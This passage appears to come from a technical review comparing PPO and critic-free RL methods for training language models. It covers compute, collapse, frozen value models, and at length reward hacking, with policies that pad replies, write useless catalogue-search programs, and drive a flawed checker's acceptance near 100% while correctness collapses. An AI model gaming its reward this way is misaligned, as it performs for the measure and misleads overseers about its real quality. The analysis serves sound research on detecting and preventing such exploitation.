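A critic can save computation by making each answer more informative. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and it used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The estimate leaves out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was shared by all the PPO runs. A developer doing only one PPO run would need about 141 GPU-hours in total, still less than half of what GRPO used.

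At 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched PPO's score with 18–29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO had the highest average score with 1,024 answers per update, and larger batches used more computation without improving it. The critic was therefore worth the extra computation when each update used few answers, but added little once the batch was large enough to average out the noise.

Several features of the study limit how far these results carry over to preference training:

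- The critics had privileged information, namely reference solutions in mathematics and the hidden grading tests in the terminal tasks. In mathematics, a critic without it gave average test scores within 0.3 points, but only with $\alpha$ at 1.5. There was no such check for the terminal agents.
- Each terminal result comes from one training run. The reported error covers repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so another run could change which method leads.
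- Both methods ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much, instead of using PPO's usual clipping. This makes the comparison of advantages fairer but says little about how errors in the critic interact with ordinary clipping.
- No run used a preference reward or a KL penalty. Short replies should need smaller batches for GRPO to catch up, if the effect of length carries over, but a noisy reward model could push the other way.

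### Do longer tasks need a critic?

A year earlier, in *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) had reported results more favourable to critics. They compared PPO with GRPO and other critic-free baselines on five classical control tasks, with ten seeds for each method. PPO clearly performed best on every task except CartPole, a short pole-balancing task. On HalfCheetah, GRPO learned nothing until they discounted later rewards.

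The critic is probably less important than this result suggests. The groups mixed attempts that started from different states, so an attempt could get a high advantage because it had an easy start. That may be why groups of 8 did better than larger ones. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) found that larger groups made training more stable and more accurate in language models, where every answer in a group shares a prompt.

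PPO also updated more often, after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while GRPO updated only after whole episodes, which last 1,000 steps in HalfCheetah. Over a million steps each, PPO had about 980 rounds of updates and GRPO about 125. Wei and colleagues fixed both problems by using shared starting states and an equal number of updates, and PPO still did better on the longest HalfCheetah task. A critic seems to help there, but by less than the earlier study implied.

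*Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of short and long tasks for language models. They trained 4-billion-parameter models on the same mathematics problems, but one model wrote a solution in a single turn and the other could run Python code over up to 16 turns. They compared GRPO with LiSAO, which uses a critic and one answer per problem. LiSAO follows the design of Hou and colleagues, but trains its critic for only ten steps before the policy starts to learn, instead of pretraining it extensively.

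| Average AIME accuracy, 2024–2026 | GRPO's lead after 100 steps | GRPO's lead after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn reasoning | 9.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Tool use | 6.0 points | −1.4 points |

When policy training began, the critic's predictions were worse than a constant guess would have been. Its explained variance was about −3 in reasoning and −5 in tool use, and did not reach zero until about step 30. Bai and colleagues blame this cold start for LiSAO's early deficit. That explanation fits tool use, where LiSAO trailed from the beginning and then caught up. It fits reasoning less well, because LiSAO fell behind there only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive.

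They suggest that a single-turn solution has little internal structure for a critic to learn. But Monte Carlo values often change sharply within a mathematical solution, so there is structure to learn, and it seems more likely that this critic hadn't learned it. The final leads are also small. The three tests contain 90 problems, so 1.4 points is little more than one problem. The methods also differed in clipping rules and problems per batch, and the reasoning and tool-use models started from different checkpoints. The experiment only weakly supports the idea that critics are more useful in long agent tasks.

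Bai and colleagues' results suggest that a poor critic does the most harm at the start of training. Their method, Li²SAO, begins with GRPO's advantages and trains the critic in the background on each answer's reward minus its group's average. Training switches to using the critic once it can tell successful answers from failed ones, which happened at about step 140. Li²SAO's final accuracy in reasoning was 67.0%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO and 61.9% for LiSAO. In tool use, it was 64.6%, compared with 61.8% for GRPO and 63.2% for LiSAO.

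The critic-based methods also finished sooner, although they had an extra model to train. On reasoning, LiSAO took 31.8 hours and Li²SAO 28.9, while GRPO took 36.4 even with the better of two ways of dividing the GPUs. GRPO can't use an answer until the slowest of the eight in its group is finished. Wei and colleagues' estimates leave out idle time, so their comparison omits this delay.

### Collapse happens with and without a critic

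Several teams found that GRPO was more likely than PPO to collapse when training agents to use a search engine. *Search-R1* (2025) reports that GRPO learned faster but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable and reached a similar final score. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that PPO reduced or prevented collapses that occurred with GRPO in simulated shopping and a box-pushing puzzle.

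*ReSeek* (2025) reports the reverse, also with search agents. With PPO, the reward and the variety of outputs often fell abruptly together, after which the model produced repetitive or meaningless text, while GRPO improved steadily. These results conflict, so the settings of each method probably matter more than whether it has a critic, as Qi and colleagues' comparison of PPO with DPPO also suggests.

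*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compares GRPO and PPO with a third method, REINFORCE, which has no critic. GRPO often collapsed, but PPO and REINFORCE were both stable. GRPO's collapse must therefore have a more specific cause than the lack of a critic. One possible cause is its division by the standard deviation. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) proposes another, lazy likelihood displacement, in which training fails to make correct answers more likely or even makes them less likely. It also mentions a practical cause identified by other researchers: the fast software that generates the answers can assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

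Stable training can still produce bad habits. In the same comparison of research agents, the policy trained with PPO searched about as often for simple questions as for multi-step ones, while the policy trained with REINFORCE searched most efficiently. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* attributes the needless searches to a biased critic that failed to penalise them. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test the critic's predictions to confirm it.

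### Repeated runs are about equally consistent

The few available comparisons don't show that less noise in each update makes repeated runs more alike. Shan and colleagues ran GRPO three times on mathematics and got average scores of 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5%, a range of 0.7 points. Their three runs of PPO with a pretrained critic had a range of 0.8 points.

Batch size seems to affect stability more than the critic does. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs with four answers per update, the standard error across three seeds was 0.5 points for GRPO and between 0.6 and 1.2 for the three versions of PPO. With 4,096 answers, it was 0.1 or 0.2 for every method. PPO had a higher average at the smallest batch size, but its results were no more consistent, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread.

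### Does the score last?

Many comparisons report each run's best checkpoint, which hides any later decline. Wei and colleagues did this in mathematics, so those results can't show whether either method held its score. In their control tasks, PPO and GRPO both stayed close to their best scores, which were only about 0.0005 higher than the average of the last ten evaluations. For the terminal agents, they reported the final checkpoint, after 200 updates, so those scores reflect any earlier decline.

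De Oliveira and colleagues found that PPO often reached the maximum CartPole score of 500 and then deteriorated rapidly, and that the critic-free methods often did better. They suspect the decline came from too many updates on an easy task, and they hadn't tuned PPO to prevent it.

Critic-free training can decline in the same way. *ProRetrieval* (2026) describes models that write small programs to search a shop's catalogue. GRPO reached its best score of 0.809 at step 300, began to decline after step 550, and had dropped sharply by step 1,200. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 0.808 and stayed there. Neither method has a critic, so a critic cannot explain why only GRPO declined.

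*ProRetrieval* credits two features of DAPO. Resampling replaces groups whose answers all get the same reward, and a clipping rule sets a higher limit on increases in a token's probability than on decreases. The paper describes this rule as restraining positive updates, but a higher limit allows larger increases, so the rule more likely helped by letting rare choices become common. Resampling is also an uncertain explanation, since Lian got the best results from DAPO without it.

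The decline in the shop task came as the policy began to write valid but useless programs that exploited loopholes in the reward. This kind of decline reflects what the policy has learned to pursue, and a smoother training method could still lead it to exploit the same loopholes.

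## Does a critic make reward exploitation worse or better?

The shop-search policies exploited their reward without a critic, so exploitation doesn't require one. A critic could still change how fast exploitation develops or how far it goes. An unstable critic might drive exploitation by producing large, erratic advantages. A good critic might dampen it by giving little credit to text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Or the critic might hardly matter, because the reward favours certain bad answers and any effective training method will teach the policy to produce them.

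In reward exploitation, the measured reward rises while the quality of the answers stalls or falls, whereas in a collapse both fall. A critic's errors can cause a collapse by pushing the policy towards text that even the reward model scores badly. But they can't make the reward model overrate a bad answer. They can only change how soon the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates.

### Do bounded rewards work by steadying the critic?

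Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the main argument that an unstable critic is to blame, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on preference data with PPO at lambda 0.95. The critic started from the weights of their reward model, which picked the better of two answers about 70% of the time. The reward kept rising during one pass through about 33,000 prompts, but at the end an AI judge preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's only 0.1% of the time, after an adjustment for length. For example, when a user wanted an introductory slide on chip design in aerospace, the policy wrote about "captivating cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens".

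Their remedy, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares an answer's score with the score of a reference answer from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

The PAR reward, averaged over several reference answers, always lies between 0 and 1. With PAR, the win rate was 70.8%, and the critic's loss was lower and steadier. Fu and colleagues hypothesise that very large rewards make values harder for the critic to learn, which makes the advantages unstable and the policy's updates too aggressive.

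The steadier loss is weak evidence for this. The loss is a squared error, so shrinking the rewards tenfold shrinks the loss a hundredfold, even if the critic predicts no better. Explained variance would have shown whether the critic had improved. Fu and colleagues also prove that the variance of the critic's targets can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. They use a $\gamma$ of 0.999, which makes the limit one million, far too high to be useful for rewards between 0 and 1.

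Their tests of other remedies, all with PPO, fit the critic explanation poorly:

| Reward | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 with the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Unbounded, from a reward model that averages the weights of five | 60.7% |
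| PAR | 70.8% |

Standardising keeps the critic's targets on a steady scale, but the policy did just as badly as with the unchanged reward. Clipping limits the reward at each moment, but the limit rises with the running mean, so training can keep pushing the policy towards higher scores. Averaging five reward models sets no limit, and it worked fairly well. These results suggest that exploitation depended on whether training kept rewarding ever higher scores from a single flawed reward model. The critic may still have played a role, because the averaged reward model may also have produced smaller scores.

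PAR also changes what the policy optimizes. When an answer scores the same as the reference, one more point of score adds about 0.25 to the reward. At 3 points above the reference it adds about 0.045, and at 5 points only 0.007. The KL penalty stays the same size, so at these three scores its weight relative to the score is 4, 22 and 150 times what it would be with the unchanged reward. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the reward and improved the win rate.

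The reward model's implied probability that an answer beats the reference matched the judge's verdicts reasonably well up to about 0.8, but became unreliable above that. PAR therefore weakens the incentive to pursue higher scores in the range where they are least reliable, which would help with any critic.

### Why a smaller effect under GRPO doesn't implicate the critic

Fu and colleagues then trained four models on helpful conversations with PPO, GRPO and A2C, a simpler method that has a critic but no clipping. PAR made less difference under GRPO. They think this supports their view that PAR works largely by stabilising the critic.

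However, GRPO's division by the standard deviation already cancels most of what PAR does. Suppose four answers score 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6 points above the reference. PAR turns these scores into 0.982, 0.985, 0.988 and 0.990, which shrinks the widest gap from 0.6 to 0.008. The division then enlarges the gaps again:

| Points above the reference | GRPO advantage without PAR | GRPO advantage with PAR |
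|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | −1.34 | −1.42 |
| 4.2 | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| 4.4 | +0.45 | +0.53 |
| 4.6 | +1.34 | +1.25 |

PPO and GRPO also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. PPO includes it in the reward, so shrinking the scores makes the penalty relatively stronger. In these experiments, PPO rescaled the advantages across each batch, but only after adding the penalty, so this didn't undo the change. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, after dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores has restored their size. PAR would therefore have had less effect under GRPO even if PPO's critic had been perfect.

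The runs without PAR are more informative:

| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Exploitation | Exploitation, then collapse | Slight exploitation late in training |
| Gemma2-9B | Exploitation, then collapse | Exploitation, then collapse | Slight exploitation late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Exploitation, then collapse | Neither | Sustained exploitation |
| Qwen3-4B | Neither | Neither | Neither |

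The Gemma2-9B runs provide the best evidence that a critic makes reward exploitation worse, because PPO and GRPO used the same learning rate and number of prompts. PPO's win rate fell to zero, while GRPO's fell only slightly. The methods still differed in their KL penalties and in how many answers they sampled per prompt.

The methods are less evenly matched in the other comparisons. With Llama3.1-8B, GRPO exploited the reward and its win rate fell from about 68% to 52%, while A2C did not exploit it. But GRPO's learning rate was 20 times A2C's. With Gemma2-2B, PPO began to exploit the reward only after about 10,000 steps. GRPO's run covered only about 8,600 prompts, though it used a higher learning rate and five answers per prompt. The amount of optimisation could therefore explain much of the difference between methods.

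During A2C training of Gemma2-2B, the reward first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 as the win rate fell, and only later dropped to about 1.7. An unstable critic is a plausible cause of the later drop, since the policy was losing the reward it was supposed to raise, but it explains the earlier rise less well. The policy may even have destabilized the critic, because as the policy moves into strange text with extreme scores, the critic has to make predictions about text unlike anything it learned from.

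### Can a critic filter out a reward model's mistakes?

Zhu and colleagues report the best evidence that a critic can reduce reward exploitation. Their method, VRPO, changes the critic in two ways. An information bottleneck makes the critic predict rewards from a compressed, noisy representation of the text. Extra losses, based on a frozen language-model output layer inside the critic, train it to retain information about the language itself, especially at tokens that are hard to predict.

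They tested VRPO on an assistant that answers phone calls for its user, with a learned and often mistaken reward model. GPT-4o rated the conversations against a fixed rubric. The table gives the average of three completion and quality scores. For the "adjusted reward model" column, they applied their changes to the reward model and trained with ordinary PPO.

| Training step | GRPO | PPO | PPO, adjusted reward model | VRPO |
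|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 50 | 83.6% | 88.2% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 88.1% |
| 150 | 39.1% | 52.4% | 55.5% | 85.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 48.1% | 49.8% | 83.8% |
| Last | 36.2% | 40.1% | 47.7% | 83.8% |

Replies grew much longer with PPO and GRPO, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a bias towards length in the reward. With VRPO, the average length stayed between 94 and 95. The difference in final scores is far too large to be a small variation between runs. But VRPO mainly delayed and slowed the decline. It didn't reach a higher peak than PPO, and it ended about two points below the starting model.

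How VRPO helped depends on lambda, which Zhu and colleagues don't report. At lambda 1, a different critic can't change the average update, so VRPO could have helped only by changing the noise, the effect of clipping or the course of early training. Below 1, it could have changed which tokens got credit.

Suppose the reward model gives a refund reply 0.2 extra points for a phrase of padding that doesn't help the customer, and 60 more tokens follow. These are the average advantages that the padding gains, if we treat the phrase as one step:

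| Critic | Lambda 0.95 | Lambda 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the reward model's score exactly | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Makes the same prediction with or without padding | +0.01 | +0.2 |

With the exact critic, the padding gets full credit for the extra reward that the reward model mistakenly gives it. With the other critic, the padding gets almost no credit at lambda 0.95, because the critic's prediction doesn't rise after the padding and the observed reward has little weight so far from the end. The last few tokens get most of the credit instead. A critic can therefore reduce exploitation only if it mispredicts the reward in a way that keeps credit from the behavior that exploits the reward model.

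It isn't obvious why VRPO's critic would be wrong in that way. A bottleneck discards details that don't help predict the reward. That should remove random noise, but if the reward model consistently overrates long replies, length helps predict its scores and the bottleneck should keep it. Zhu and colleagues also measure explained variance against targets that include the critic's own predictions, so the rise they report doesn't show that the critic became more accurate.

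The direct evidence that VRPO improves credit assignment is thin, and it comes from mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions rather than dialogue. The VRPO paper compares the 20 tokens with the highest advantages in each answer with keywords chosen by GPT-4o. On average, those tokens covered 26.8% of the keywords with VRPO and 24.0% with PPO, but VRPO did worse on two of the seven question sets. At lambda 1, even a clear improvement on this measure wouldn't mean much, because the differences between tokens would come entirely from the baseline.

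GRPO's early decline also doesn't show that removing the critic caused it. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science problems, using unreliable labels from a majority vote among the model's own answers. GRPO lowered average accuracy from 22.4% to 14.4% and PPO lowered it to 20.6%, but Dr. GRPO, which also has no critic, raised it to 23.7%. VRPO reached 25.1%, a lead over Dr. GRPO equivalent to solving about three more problems on one 30-problem test. Zhu and colleagues didn't report Dr. GRPO's results on the dialogue task, which would have been especially useful because Dr. GRPO removes GRPO's bias towards long failed answers.

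### What happens when a critic gives repetitive text a low value?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and reasoning problems, using PPO with lambda 1 and no KL penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They updated the critic 12 times per policy update. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that the critic "effectively identifies and devalues repetitive response patterns" and that this makes advantages more robust and training more stable.

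At lambda 1, the critic's lower prediction does not penalize repetition. It shrinks the penalty on the later tokens of a failed answer and raises the credit for later tokens in the rare answers that succeed anyway, so the average update is the same as with a group-average baseline.

A critic helps by reducing noise. This could well make training more stable, as Hu and colleagues found, but the outcome reward, not the critic, discourages repetition.

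Repetition also earned the policy no reward in this experiment, so it wasn't reward exploitation. The critic gave repetitive text a low value because that text usually led to answers the checker rejected. If a preference reward model overrated repetitive text, a critic trained on its scores would give that text a high value. The result therefore doesn't extend to cases where the reward is wrong. The same limit applies to Shan and colleagues' claim that value estimates resist reward hacking.

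### How far does exploitation go without a critic?

Errors in the reward can be enough to cause exploitation without a learned critic. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models against a flawed automatic check using GRPO, which has no critic. After only 320 sampled answers, the check accepted 99.4% of test answers, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. All five runs changed in the same direction. The starting model had already learned to produce many of the wrong answers that the check accepted, which helps explain why the change was so fast.

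That experiment still used noisy updates from small samples. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, also removed the noise. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the average update exactly. They used the exact average reward as the baseline. A flawed checker accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

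The starting model's accepted answers were wrong 12.8% of the time. When each wrong answer counted as correct on only one problem, training reduced this to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, it averaged 16.0% after training, though the runs varied so much that this small increase could be chance. Tripling the learning rate led to clear exploitation. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

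The cause is that all the problems train the same network. Suppose the policy passes a share $V$ of the checks, and a share $u$ of the problems accept a particular wrong answer. That answer gets an advantage of $1-V$ where the checker accepts it and $-V$ elsewhere. If the model is equally likely to give it on every problem and each problem influences the others equally, the average push is

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

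At a pass rate of 0.5, training makes a wrong answer more likely if it is accepted on 60% of problems, and less likely if it is accepted on 25%. At a pass rate of 0.8, training makes both less likely. This is a simplification, because real updates also act through other answers, but it shows why a widely accepted mistake is more dangerous than many isolated ones. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy of the network, the effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared.

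In preference training, a reward model that overrates flattery on almost every prompt would be like the wrong answer accepted on all 64 problems. One that overrates a particular phrase about refunds would be closer to an isolated mistake. This comparison is speculative, since Li, Pandey and Chen planted the mistakes in a very small model. But the experiment does show that reward exploitation can occur without an inaccurate critic, because it had no learned critic and no sampling noise.

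In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence with preference reward models. They used a larger model in place of human raters, trained a smaller reward model on its choices, and later used the larger model to judge the trained policies. They trained the policies with Dr. GRPO, which does not use a critic.

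The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes a reply more or less common. If the reward model overrates a padded reply enough to lift it above the group average, training makes that reply more common when it should make it rarer. The study measured how often the small reward model got the sign wrong, using the large model's sign on the same answers as the reference. The share of wrong signs grew as training with Dr. GRPO went on. By the time the policy had moved far from its starting point, the small model's accuracy at comparing the policy's answers had dropped towards 50%, the level expected from guessing.

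Their remedy, SignCert-PO, estimates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse an answer's sign:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

Here $A_j$ is the answer's advantage, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of it, and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. A low $\Delta_j$ means a small change would reverse the advantage's sign. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets how cautious the method is. This shrinks the advantages of doubtful answers and reverses those of the most doubtful ones.

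| Win rate against human-written references | Starting model | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On instruction-following tasks, Dr. GRPO left both models worse than before training. SignCert-PO improved both using only the reward model's own features, which strongly suggests that the reward model was the main problem. But with a KL coefficient of 0.001, quality collapsed under both methods. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings using the larger model's judgments, which developers wouldn't have in ordinary training.

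Errors in either the reward model or the learned critic can give an answer's advantage the wrong sign. When lambda is 1, the critic's errors cancel on average. But if the reward model overrates one kind of answer and not another, sampling more answers doesn't cancel that error.

The training method can still matter, because exploitation can vary substantially between methods for reasons unrelated to a critic. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods without critics on questions about images, using a deliberately bad reward rule that gave +5 for one exact refusal and −1 for anything else. An AI judge classed 48–53% of GRPO's answers as exploitation, compared with 67–68% of RLOO's. DAPO's share fell from 67% with a 2-billion-parameter model to 46% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

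Yao and colleagues argue that GRPO's division dilutes the extreme reward. In a group of eight with one such refusal, the refusal's advantage is +2.6 with GRPO and +6 with RLOO. But the division shrinks every advantage in the group by the same factor, so GRPO takes a smaller step in the same direction. GRPO also raised the reward most slowly in their 2-billion-parameter runs, and might have exploited it as much as the other methods with more training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues instead that the division makes exploitation worse by amplifying unreliable scores. This can happen when the scores in a group are nearly equal.

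### What would a clean test hold fixed?

The studies differ in so many ways that their results are hard to combine:

| Study | Reward | Critic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Preference reward model | Learned in PPO and A2C, none in GRPO | Exploitation with and without a critic; collapse only with one |
| Zhu and colleagues, dialogue | Noisy learned reward model | VRPO's, an ordinary one or none | VRPO's critic greatly slowed the decline |
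| Hu and colleagues | Answer check | Learned, lambda 1 | Low values for repetitive text, stable training |
| *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | Flawed automatic check | None | Acceptance near 100%, correctness near zero |
| Li, Pandey and Chen | Checker with planted errors | None, exact baseline | Exploitation grew when more problems shared an error |
| Ono and colleagues | Preference reward model | None | Wrong signs increased; discounting doubtful scores helped |
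| Yao and colleagues | Deliberately bad rule | None | Exploitation varied between methods |

The evidence that a flawed reward is enough to cause exploitation is much stronger than the evidence on how a critic changes the result. VRPO suggests that the critic's effect can be large, but the cause is uncertain because the lambda value is missing. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a critic seems more closely linked to collapse than to exploitation.

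A clean test would keep the following the same in every run: the frozen reward model, starting policy, prompts, number of answers per prompt, learning rate, clipping rule, treatment of length, and the form and strength of the KL penalty. It would also scale advantages the same way, which means removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The runs would differ only in random seed, lambda and the source of the value estimates, which would be a group average, an ordinary critic, a critic like VRPO's, or Monte Carlo values. Each source would be tested with several seeds at lambda 1 and, except for the group average, also at 0.95.

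Ono and colleagues use a larger model in place of human raters, which would make it possible to track true quality throughout training. A study should compare policies at the same measured reward as well as after the same number of updates. Otherwise, a critic would seem to cause exploitation if it simply sped up learning, or to prevent it if it slowed learning down.

If only the reward matters, policies with the same measured reward should be about equally good, whichever value estimates they trained with. If the critic's errors drive exploitation, training with Monte Carlo values should produce better answers at the same reward than training with the critic's values, especially at lambda 0.95. If VRPO's critic reduces exploitation by not giving credit to padding, its advantage should be clear at lambda 0.95 and mostly disappear at lambda 1.

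## What happens when the policy is optimised against a learned value directly?

In PPO, the reward at the end of each answer keeps correcting the critic, even when lambda is 0. Some methods remove this correction. They train a value model in advance, freeze it, and train the policy to write text that the value model scores highly. This also rewards the policy for writing text whose value the model overestimates.

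### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an assistant has ten possible replies to a customer, and each has a true 50% chance of approval. A value model estimates each chance with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 0.65. With 100 replies to choose from, the highest averages 0.75, and with 1,000 it averages 0.82. In general,

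$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i (V_i + \varepsilon_i)\big] \ge \max_i V_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the true value of option $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error in its estimate. Picking the highest estimate favours options with lucky errors.

In this example the mistake costs nothing, because all the replies are equally good. It becomes costly when the value model is less accurate about some replies than others. Suppose familiar replies have a true value of 0.6 and an error of 0.02, while strange ones have a true value of 0.4 and an error of 0.15. The assistant picks whichever reply has the highest estimate:

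| Replies of each kind | Chance of picking a strange reply | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.40 |

A wider choice makes the result worse, even though the value model is right on average about both kinds of reply.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that this happens in simulated robot control, where the policy gradually adjusts its actions to raise the critic's prediction instead of comparing options. A small step that follows the critic raises the predicted value at least as much as an equally small step that follows the true value, but raises the true value no more than that step does. Unless the critic's predictions start too low, it therefore ends up overestimating the new policy's value. The researchers compared the predictions of the DDPG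 method with the average return from 1,000 attempts at two tasks, walking and hopping, and found clear overestimation. The errors also compounded, because the critic's training targets included its own predictions for actions the policy had chosen to raise those predictions.

Their remedy trains two critics and uses the lower prediction in the targets. They prefer underestimates because a policy avoids actions that look bad, so those errors don't spread. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes a second part, which adds random noise to the actions in the targets. Similar actions then get similar values, and the policy can't settle on a narrow peak in the critic's predictions. This is harder to do with text, where changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

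### Training on a frozen value model

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, apply a fixed value model to preference training. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), has two stages. They first train what they call a global value model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answer each prompt and every answer has a score. The model predicts a value for each token. Its target at the last token is the answer's score, and its target at each earlier token is the value it predicts for the next token in that answer.

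They then freeze the value model and train the policy on about 10,000 prompts with PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty. The advantage of each token is simply the frozen model's prediction:

$$\hat A_t = Q_\phi(\tau, s_t, y_t).$$

Here $Q_\phi$ estimates the value after the policy adds token $y_t$ to the text $s_t$, and $\tau$ is a sample of question–answer pairs meant to inform the value model about the policy's behaviour. No reward model scores the policy's new answers, so neither the policy nor the value model receives an observed reward for them.

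Huang and colleagues argue that training a value model directly is "informationally equivalent" to training a reward model and then a critic. They reason that once the preference data are fixed, the reward model contains all the information about human preferences that training will use, and a critic trained on its scores adds no new judgments.

The argument is right about preferences but leaves out the policy. Preference data can show how good each possible ending is, but only the policy's answers show how likely it is to write each one. In the refund example, a correct first sentence has a value of 0.8 if the policy invents a refund rule in the next sentence 20% of the time. With the raters' preferences unchanged, that value rises to 0.95 if training eliminates the inventions and falls to 0.5 if they become three times as common.

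Huang and colleagues support their argument with a lemma that the two approaches give nearly the same update if both value estimates are close to the current policy's true values. But the dispute is about whether a frozen model stays close to those values as the policy changes. The sample $\tau$ could help, since the value model might learn to recognise different kinds of policy from it. The model would still have to extrapolate to a policy unlike any in its data, and Huang and colleagues elsewhere describe it as "policy-agnostic". They acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when the policy changes a lot.

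### How far can a policy improve on the data's values?

A value model that predicts how well the data's writers would do can still be useful. If it is exact, choosing the token it rates highest at every point gives a policy at least as good as those writers. This single round of improvement has been studied in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset without trying anything new. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) found that one round, with the policy kept near the data, beat earlier methods that repeatedly re-estimate values on much of a standard set of control tasks. They attribute the weaker results of the repeated methods to errors in noisy value estimates, which grow as those methods repeatedly optimise the policy against them.

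This is a better defence of DVPO than the claim of equivalence. Freezing the value model prevents the feedback loop that Fujimoto and colleagues found, because the model never learns from its own overestimates of the new policy. But *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) notes that one round doesn't guarantee the best behaviour in general.

For example, suppose some replies in the data open by promising to state the refund deadline, but get it right only half the time. This opening has a value of 0.5, while referring the customer to the help desk has a value of 0.6. Training against the frozen model can teach the policy to state the right deadline, which might raise the true value of the promise to 0.95. But the frozen model still assigns the promise a value of 0.5, so training continues to favour the help desk. If the critic were updated as the policy changed, training would eventually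 favour the promise instead.

The defence also assumes that the value estimates are accurate for every action the policy chooses. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) points out that a learned policy may choose actions that are rare in the dataset, and value estimates for those actions rely on extrapolation. The strange replies in the table above are actions of this kind.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can follow such errors. If it applies to each next token separately and training runs to completion, the policy settles at

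$$\pi(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\, e^{Q_\phi(s,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.05, the setting Huang and colleagues use, overrating a token by 0.1 multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which would raise a 5% chance to 28%. Real training stops well short of this point, but a modest error can still matter if nothing corrects it.

### What the DVPO results show

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of open-ended prompts with an AI judge. The table gives the scores on Arena-Hard, followed by those on AlpacaEval 2:

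| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, from a base model | 10.4 / 8.2 | 13.5 / 11.5 | 13.4 / 10.9 | 15.1 / 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, from a base model | 10.3 / 9.8 | 11.7 / 11.1 | 10.4 / 10.3 | 11.8 / 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 12.6 / 17.1 | 19.4 / 19.6 | 21.8 / 27.2 | 24.7 / 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 20.6 / 34.4 | 36.3 / 35.0 | 34.1 / 35.2 | 39.2 / 42.6 |

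DVPO had the highest score in every case, though some of its leads are too small to mean much. For the 3B model, it also used less memory per GPU than PPO (28 GB versus 41 GB) and took less time per step (13 seconds versus 23). A frozen value model can clearly improve a policy over a short run.

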